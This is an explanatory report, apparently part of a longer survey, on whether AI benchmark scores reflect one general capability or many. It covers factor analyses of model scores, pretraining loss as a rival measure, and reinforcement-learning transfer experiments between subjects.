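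Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on VPCT, a test of simple physics in pictures, but people without specialist training do no better than chance on GPQA. Many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on the other two. A single factor cannot explain both patterns, because if success on every test rises with the same ability, whoever has more of it should do better on all of them.

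An extension of the ECI from September 2026 deals with this by including nine groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. In the one-factor version, the developers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. The full version gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark a loading on each of them. The formula multiplies each ability by its loading, adds the results and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

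| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, biology and chemistry questions | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
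| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, as no recent model has taken the main tests |

Every model since 2023 has outscored all the groups of people on science questions, but on fluid intelligence the trend would reach expert level only in the spring of 2027. AI would therefore match experts on fluid intelligence about four years later than on science questions, even though scores on both have been rising. The best model gets 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts, but this science test rewards knowing facts from a whole field, which is only part of doing research.

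The comparison also gives some support to the view that research tasks will be automated within a narrow window. Long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles probably resemble research more than science questions do. In the forecasts, AI passes committees of experts on long tasks by mid-2027, only months after it matches individual experts on puzzles. The best performers on the puzzles would stay ahead of AI until about mid-2028.

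All of these dates are uncertain. Only 6% of the table is filled, with about six scores for each test-taker, and at first different runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. To stabilize the results, the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed people differently from the other six. In those four, AI was still below the average person on fluid intelligence but about to pass every group on long tasks. The human scores for long tasks also come from only a handful of measurements.

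The four-factor version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-factor version, but that doesn't make four the right number. Some of the improvement comes from including people, so it doesn't show that differences between AI models need four factors to explain them. The case for more than one factor doesn't depend on these calculations, because it follows from people beating AI on some tests and losing to it on others.

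### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

Benchmarks measure what a finished model can do, whereas pretraining loss measures an earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its "perplexity", the same measure on a different scale, would be 2.

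In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from this one process. His argument offers a possible cause for the one-factor idea. If better prediction makes a model better at everything, it should also make the model better at research tasks. Pachocki proposes that AI companies use loss as a shared measure for setting limits on how fast to advance. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, is harder to max out than a benchmark, and can be measured before the later stages of training.

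In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures.

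| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The losses are comparable only within each company, because each uses its own text. The capability scores are not comparable with the public ECI either. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.)

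OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite a clearly better loss, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

Loss and estimated ability diverged for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over most of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Ho and colleagues' ability estimate rose from 1.60 to 2.65, which by their formula corresponds to a time horizon nearly 50 times as long.

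In 2026, by contrast, loss improved much faster than measured capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on code from the company's own software. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If loss determined when research tasks are automated, a window of 28 months at the old pace would shrink to four months. But according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

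The relationship between loss and capability score is unstable across Anthropic's models. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by over five times as much, 0.011, but the score rose by only 4.8 points. OpenAI's sudden acceleration could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the sample of text was small.

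Loss is therefore not a reliable measure of a general capability, though one may still exist, since reinforcement learning may raise the same ability that pretraining does. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so a 22-point gain from it may help less with the hardest research tasks, such as choosing research directions, than the same gain from better pretraining would.

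Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss, and that they would have a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather track loss alongside an index like the ECI, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of the work still involves people.

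## Factor analyses of model scores

A correlation compares two benchmarks at a time, and a set of twelve benchmarks has 66 pairs. Factor analysis summarises all the pairs together by finding the fewest underlying variables, called factors, needed to reproduce their correlations. Researchers have reported anything from one to eight factors for AI models. They studied different models and tests, but their results differ partly because the method leaves the analyst several choices.

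### Components and factors

Principal component analysis is the simpler of the two main methods. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.) This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so dividing the first eigenvalue by that number gives the first component's share of the total variance.

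Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r. The best weights are then equal, and the share is easy to work out:

first eigenvalue = 1 + (K − 1) × r

share of total variance = r + (1 − r) / K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks and a first component that explained 79.4% of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had correlated at 0.79, the first component would have explained 81%. So when correlations are fairly even, the first component's share adds little information beyond the average correlation. The share is also never zero. Four unrelated benchmarks would give 25% even with unlimited data, and more in a small sample.

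Factor analysis proper adds an assumption about where the scores come from. Each rescaled score is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that test:

score = loading × factor + specific part

The specific part contains both random error and any ability that only this test requires. Since the specific parts are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their correlations are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. An analyst who has only the correlations can calculate the loadings from them. For example, 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 is 0.81, the square of the first loading.

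The squared loadings in this example add up to 1.70, so the factor accounts for 57% of the total variance of 3. It accounts for 100% of the common variance, which is the variance the tests share. The first principal component of the same scores accounts for 69% of the total variance, because a component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. A general factor in the same data can therefore be reported as 57%, 69% or 100%, and published studies use all three kinds of percentage.

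When there are several factors, infinitely many sets of them reproduce the correlations equally well, just as one can describe a position in a city by its distance north and east or by its distance along two diagonal streets. Analysts usually pick the set in which each test loads mainly on one factor, a step they call rotation. Rotation moves variance between factors without changing the fit, so it can make a general factor look smaller.

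### How many factors to keep

Twelve benchmarks always yield twelve components, and the analyst has to decide which to keep. The oldest common rule, from the psychologist Henry Kaiser, is to keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, since they account for more variance than a single test. But in a finite sample, even unrelated tests correlate by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps the first factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue in 95% of them. Each later factor is tested in the same way, against the random tables' eigenvalues of the same rank. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes a case where the two rules disagree. For nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule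 keeps the second factor. But random tables of that size produce second eigenvalues of up to 1.92, so parallel analysis keeps only the first factor.

Parallel analysis has the opposite weakness when the first factor is very strong. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven combined. The second needed to exceed 1.57, or 64% of that remainder, to pass. It was 0.91, about four times the average of those eleven. In Krakauer's main set of five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue left 0.50 and the threshold for the second was 1.48, so no second factor could have passed, however real it was. When parallel analysis finds only one factor, the others are small compared with the first but aren't necessarily noise. A third rule, which weighs how well the factors fit against how many there are, gave four factors for Zhu's data.

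### From three factors to one, and to eight

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues published an early factor analysis of language models, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes as the first to analyse them using latent factors. They studied models with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest factor. It explained 33% of the common variance and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. But the study had barely more models than tasks, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards.

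A year later, Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 open models and analyzed the remaining 591. The scores fit a statistical model with a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Every test loaded on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find abilities like those psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but statistical models built on those categories did not fit.

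Later work also mostly finds one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the tests itself, and found one factor that explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.76. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average benchmark scores, but the picture version of one test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the puzzles are an exception.

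Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker first component, which explained about half the variance. Epoch AI used the data behind its capabilities index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models. Half the variance implies an average correlation between benchmarks of roughly 0.5, well below the 0.73 Epoch AI found for pairs of benchmarks with scores from many models. The filled-in scores for rarely used benchmarks may explain some of the difference.

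Epoch AI's second component only just reached the threshold in parallel analysis, but it is easy to interpret. Simulated office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio have positive weights, while video questions, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics have negative weights. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic seems to have made its models unusually good at long practical tasks but not equally good at advanced mathematics. If so, a developer's priorities can change the order in which its models become able to do different kinds of work, though the second component is small.

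Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed answers to individual questions instead of benchmark totals. They compared six possible structures by how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. A single general factor scored 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors without a general one also scored 0.95, but they could not explain why benchmarks correlate with one another. Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred the structure with a general factor and six specific ones.

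Zhu reports the highest count, from Maimon and colleagues' *From benchmarks to skills* (2026), which found eight factors.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2, one of them general | Best fit among proposed structures |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
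| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | 7, one of them general | Comparison of six structures |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Eigenvalue above 1, and a target for total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

The number of factors is a poor guide to how many separate abilities AI models have. Kearns found five factors in 19 tests that all come from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and consist of short multiple-choice puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. Zhu found only one factor in twelve tests that range from graduate science to banking procedures. The difference arises largely because Kearns's sample included thousands of models. Chance correlations are tiny in a sample that large, so parallel analysis can pick up much smaller factors. Kaiser's rule, which counts each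 eigenvalue above 1 as a factor, is unreliable for a different reason on data like Maimon and colleagues', which covers 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Even random scores for that many models and benchmarks would produce well over a dozen eigenvalues above 1.

### Adjusting for size and release date

In human mental tests, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. Most of the shares for AI models are higher, but the sets of models tested mix old with new and small with large, which raises every correlation.

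To remove the effect of model size, Kearns fitted a curve of score against number of parameters for each of the 19 tests, then recorded how far each model was above or below the curve. These differences measure how well each model does for its size. When they replaced the original scores, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tests became slightly negatively correlated. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but most of it remained. Parallel analysis kept six factors instead of five.

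Kearns's thesis also reports a larger fall, from 72% of the common variance for the largest factor to 41%, but most or all of it came from converting the scores to log-odds rather than from adjusting for size. With log-odds and no adjustment for size, the largest factor's share was also 41%, and the second factor's was 37%. When Zhu tried the same conversion, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, so the effect depends on which tests have scores near those ends. Since a change of scale can move the share this much in either direction, the share is not a precise measurement of anything about the models.

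Hardy and colleagues estimated how each of their seven factors changes with model size, after allowing for who submitted the model and how it was tuned. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the specific factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, by 0.52. The effect on the other five was 0.13 or less. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on the specific factor for instruction-following and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. Bigger models seem to improve broadly, while some kinds of extra training improve one skill and may weaken another.

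Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models any more, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu wrote down four predictions and the thresholds they had to meet before collecting the scores.

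The first was that the largest factor would account for more than half of the common variance. It accounted for 74.5% in an analysis with three factors. (With only one factor, the share would be 100% by definition.) The second concerned release date, which predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor. Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on how much better or worse each model scored than the line predicted for its release date. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6%.

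That was a drop of 14.9 points, just short of Zhu's threshold of 15, so the prediction failed. The near miss is unimportant because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which means the adjusted share could plausibly be as low as 42% or slightly higher than the original. Zhu explains that the threshold came from misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as an effect of size. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 models, the share fell from 90.2% to 66.1%. Parallel analysis still kept a single factor after the adjustment.

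Krakauer made the same adjustment for 19 models released up to early 2025. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. Unlike in the invented example, release dates don't explain all of the correlation. Models that are unusually good at one benchmark for their release date tend to be unusually good at the others.

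This kind of correlation is better evidence about untested research tasks, but it doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability. For example, a laboratory with more money can collect better training data for every subject at once.

### Benchmarks that resemble paid work

Zhu's other two predictions were about whether tests that resemble jobs measure something that academic tests don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks resembled jobs: GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work; Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which involve serving a simulated customer while following company rules. If such tests formed a separate factor, progress in mathematics and science would be a poor guide to progress in practical work.

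The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, all four loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. The second factor was mostly academic knowledge and the third mostly hard physics. But the work factor correlated at 0.67 with the physics factor, and the loadings were uncertain, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench. The work factor also included Terminal-Bench Hard and a test of broad knowledge that penalises wrong guesses, neither of which Zhu had classed as economic.

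The fourth prediction was that several factors would forecast a work benchmark better than a single index. Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, for models that had played no part in the fitting. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors accounted for 81%, and the typical error shrank from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.43. (The first factor alone managed only 11%, apparently because the scores Zhu calculated for it leave out most of what it shares with the other two.)

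The improvement is small but probably real for this kind of prediction. The squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.055, and it fell further as Zhu increased the number of factors to five. The average improvement was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks than for the work benchmarks. However, Zhu got these results with methods that add up weighted scores. Two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the plain average, possibly because 96 configurations are too few for them.

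So there is some structure beyond the general factor, although too little for parallel analysis to detect. For a laboratory, it matters more that a simple average of eleven benchmarks predicts about three quarters of the differences between models on an unfamiliar work benchmark. This test was somewhat easy, because the eleven included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu did not try predicting all four work benchmarks from the other eight, which would be closer to predicting research ability from existing tests.

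### Is the general factor weakening?

If new models are becoming more specialised, correlations between older models' scores would be a poor guide to how research tasks will be automated. Krakauer argues that this has been happening since 2024. He divided models into four periods and calculated the first component within each, on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

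| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share needed to pass parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | No test made |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | No test possible |

Krakauer's explanation is that every laboratory used the same method in 2023, training larger models on more text, and that their methods then diverged. The last period includes o1 and DeepSeek R1, early "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

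The last row can't support that conclusion because it has only four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer notes that parallel analysis is impossible with so few. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average by chance. A result of 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor, and also with a strong one that didn't happen to appear in these four models.

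The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models but is still uncertain. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven models has one from about −0.05 to 0.96. Adding a graduate science benchmark gives a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, but the models are mostly the same.

Another possible cause is that the benchmarks became too easy. The average score on Krakauer's five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, and scores on MMLU seem to level off at about 94%. As models bunch together near the top, chance accounts for more of the remaining difference between their scores. Suppose each benchmark score has a random error of 2 points. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability will correlate at 0.96 if true ability spreads models 10 points apart, but at only 0.50 if the spread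 shrinks to 2 points.

Krakauer also finds signs of specialisation after subtracting the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores on the five benchmarks are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But the first component is almost an equally weighted average of the benchmarks, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. For five tests, this gives an expected average correlation of −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there may be two loose groups of skills.

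Larger samples from 2026 contain many reasoning models and still have a dominant factor. Zhu's first component explained 79.4% of the total variance, and Haznitrama and colleagues' factor explained 75%. These figures don't refute Krakauer, because they combine models from different dates, and he compared models within periods to avoid this. Nobody has compared the factor's strength across years using dozens of models from each year and benchmarks that none of them had come close to mastering. A modest weakening since early 2024 is plausible and consistent with Epoch AI's component for Claude models, but a collapse is unlikely.

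### What variance shares leave out

These analyses start by rescaling the scores, which discards the information that matters most for predicting when tasks will be automated. The rescaling removes offsets, as a correlation does, and dividing by the spread also removes differences in pace. In Krakauer's data, scores on competition mathematics rose by 34 percentage points a year and scores on MMLU by 9, partly because MMLU was nearer its ceiling. Yet all five benchmarks had similar weights on the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46.

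Hardy and colleagues found that 43% of the variation in leaderboard scores came from some benchmarks being harder than others, far more than from any other source they identified. A factor analysis of the same scores would ignore these differences in difficulty, even though they separate the first task to be automated from the last.

A high share does support the narrower expectation that the models that lead on current benchmarks would probably also lead on a good new test of planning experiments. A laboratory could reasonably try its best general model first.

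Even the narrower expectation is weaker for work unlike anything in the benchmark sets. The tests closest to research in Zhu's set are SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, and CritPt, a set of physics problems that look unsolved but have known answers. In both, the model is given each problem, and a program can mark the result. None of the twelve benchmarks requires a model to decide what is worth studying or to abandon a project that is going badly.

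Adding one such test would barely lower the first component's share, just as a single factor still explained 95% of the variation when three of sixty tasks were unrelated. A factor also has to connect at least two tests, so if only one test measured research judgement, factor analysis would treat that ability as part of the test's specific variance, together with random error.

Factor analysis also can't show how an ability relates to others until models differ in it, and by then some models can already do part of the work. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, CritPt had a loading of 0.99 on the physics factor and almost none on the other two. This might mean that research-level physics is a separate ability, but most models score close to zero on CritPt, so the result depends heavily on the few that don't. Most models would probably also score close to zero at first on the first good test of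 choosing research directions.

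## Why scores rise together

Scores could rise together because one ability drives them all, or because AI companies work on many skills at once. Researchers can help separate these explanations by training a model to improve at one skill and checking whether others improve too.

### One ability or many purchases

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

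AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo, a 2016 program, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI has one general capability or many separate skills that developers happen to improve together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that practice at one skill never helps another. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on any skill raises the log-odds of success at it by the same amount, and that all developers divide their budgets between skills in the same proportions. A developer with twice the budget will then score higher on every test by the same amount in log-odds. Measured this way, scores will correlate perfectly across tests, and factor analysis will find a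 single general factor that reflects only the size of each developer's budget.

In this example, spending less on a task delays AI's progress at it. If developers spend a sixteenth as much on planning experiments as on coding, spending on planning is always four doublings behind. If both budgets double every year, AI reaches any given level at planning four years after it does at coding. In the deep world, planning would improve along with coding even if nobody spent anything on it, although it could still start from a lower level.

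Even in a contingent world, research tasks could be automated within a short time of each other. Once AI had automated coding, companies could shift their spending to the remaining tasks. This would work only if more spending led to progress on them. Spending brings quick progress when a program can grade the answers or the internet has many examples. It brings much less when experts disagree about what a good answer is, or when few people have written down how they reached one.

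Burnham treats the second component in Epoch AI's benchmark data, on which Claude models score highest, as weak evidence for the contingent world. Companies also spend heavily on specialised training data, which might be stronger evidence, but they could be buying it even if skills transfer well. A better test would be whether an unusual benchmark correlates with the rest. Outsiders can't easily choose one, because they don't know what the models saw in training. *How to game the METR plot* raises this problem for time horizons. Most of METR's tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are hacking challenges or machine learning engineering, and OpenAI has said that it targets those skills. Some of the rise in time horizons may therefore come from training on those skills directly.

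### The same dispute about human intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests by a single cause, which he compared to mental energy. His explanation corresponds to the deep world.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a single cause. In his account, the mind has a very large number of small independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share elements. If one test draws on a random fraction p of the elements and another on a random fraction q, then

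correlation = √(p × q)

To derive this, suppose there are N elements that vary equally between people, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. The two tests share about p × q × N elements, so their covariance is about p × q × N. Their variances are p × N and q × N. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a correlation of about √(p × q).

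This correlation is the product of √p and √q, and in a one-factor model every correlation is the product of two loadings. So Thomson's tests fit a one-factor model perfectly even though no single ability exists. We would see the median correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks if each benchmark drew on a random 73% of the elements.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that separate abilities become correlated as a child develops because they help one another grow. A child who reads well, for example, learns more from a mathematics book. Something similar could happen in AI if a model that writes good code helps its developer produce training problems in other subjects.

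These theories predict different results when a developer trains one skill. If Spearman's account holds for AI, anything that raises the general ability raises every score. On Thomson's account, the gain in another skill depends on how many elements the two share, and it can be larger in one direction than the other. If arithmetic uses 40 elements, and physics uses those 40 plus 40 more, then practising physics improves all the elements of arithmetic, but practising arithmetic improves only half the elements of physics. Under mutualism, gains spread gradually, and only to abilities that the improved one helps.

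Krakauer applies the dispute to language models, distinguishing a shared mechanism, such as the design nearly all of them use, from shared training text and general improvement over time. To find out which matters more, he removed the general factor and checked whether the same benchmarks stayed grouped together in different periods. The broad groups mostly persisted, but the remaining correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. With only seven models in each period, chance could account for much of that fall. Training experiments give more direct evidence.

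### Training one skill and testing others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with reinforcement learning in four separate runs. Each run used 5,000 problems from one subject: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems involve working out who is lying, and the puzzles come in 36 types. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on each subject's test.

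| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points whatever the model practised, but logic and puzzle scores rose a lot only when the model practised those tasks directly. This pattern looks more like Thomson's overlapping elements than a single ability or fully independent abilities.

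Some of the gains are not gains in reasoning, though. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a form the marking program accepted. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond both before and after mathematics training.

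*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar effect. Training a model to find counterexamples raised its score on a separate mathematics test from 13% to 65%. But 42 of those 52 points came during an initial stage in which the model imitated examples and also learned to format its answers as the test required.

Yin and colleagues provide better evidence of real transfer. They sorted the untrained model's errors on a mathematics test and found that only 1.8% of its answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Training on mathematics, on questions from many subjects, or on ordinary chat requests each reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to between 20% and 22%. Mathematics training also raised the score on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming.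 Format probably explains part of that rise, because a version of the model with twice as many parameters started at only 32.9% and finished at 87.2%, and the bigger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming before training.

Yang and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits from almost any training because the model had already learned a lot of it from its pretraining text, and reinforcement learning brings it out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same division across six subjects. Mathematics, coding and science improved with practice in other subjects. Logic, simulation and work with tables, which are rarer in pretraining text, mostly needed their own practice. Yin and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because 1,000 chat requests produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and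 5,000 added little.

If this explanation is right, transfer depends on what people have written down. The internet contains millions of worked mathematics problems, but very few full records of how a research team chose between two projects. Published papers mostly describe projects that worked. Training a model on coding might therefore bring out little skill at choosing projects.

Transfer is also weaker on harder tests. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that practice in other subjects helped much less on competition mathematics and competitive programming than on easier tests in the same subjects. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, chat training matched mathematics training on ordinary problems, but on a hard competition it raised the score by 4.0 points, while mathematics training raised it by 6.6.

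### When training one skill harms another

Training a model on one subject can also undo its progress in another. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When they reversed the order, the final science score was 40.8%. Training on science before or after logic lowered the logic score by five to eight points.

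A developer can avoid most of these losses by training on all the skills at once, so the losses don't show that the skills conflict. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic problems in one training run, the logic score reached 95.4%, compared with 88.1% from training on logic alone. Science improved slightly and mathematics fell by about two points. Training on everything at once would also make the scores of the developer's models rise together.

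Several experiments have found that training transfers unevenly between skills, but their results differ enough that any one of them is a poor guide to which skills will transfer. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made coding worse. Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit for puzzles, and Yin and colleagues found a large benefit for coding. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models before and after training on mathematics, code or both. The models gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. Training on knowledge-heavy tasks, however, helped with mathematics and code.

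Two further experiments trained abilities that researchers use in every field. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained models to improve their answers over a conversation with a teacher. Models that practised on mathematics also became better at using feedback on code. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Practice on mathematics helped with code, but practice on code helped little with mathematics. One likely reason is that tests for code are less reliable, since a buggy program can pass them. If so, unreliable marking limits how far a skill spreads, and marks for research decisions would be much less reliable than tests for code.

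A developer can also use a stronger model to train a weaker one. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that a student model improved at mathematics even when its teacher corrected only its answers to coding and science questions. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. A skill in one model can therefore spread quickly to others, but this method doesn't explain how the first model would acquire good research judgement.

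### Tasks that no program can mark

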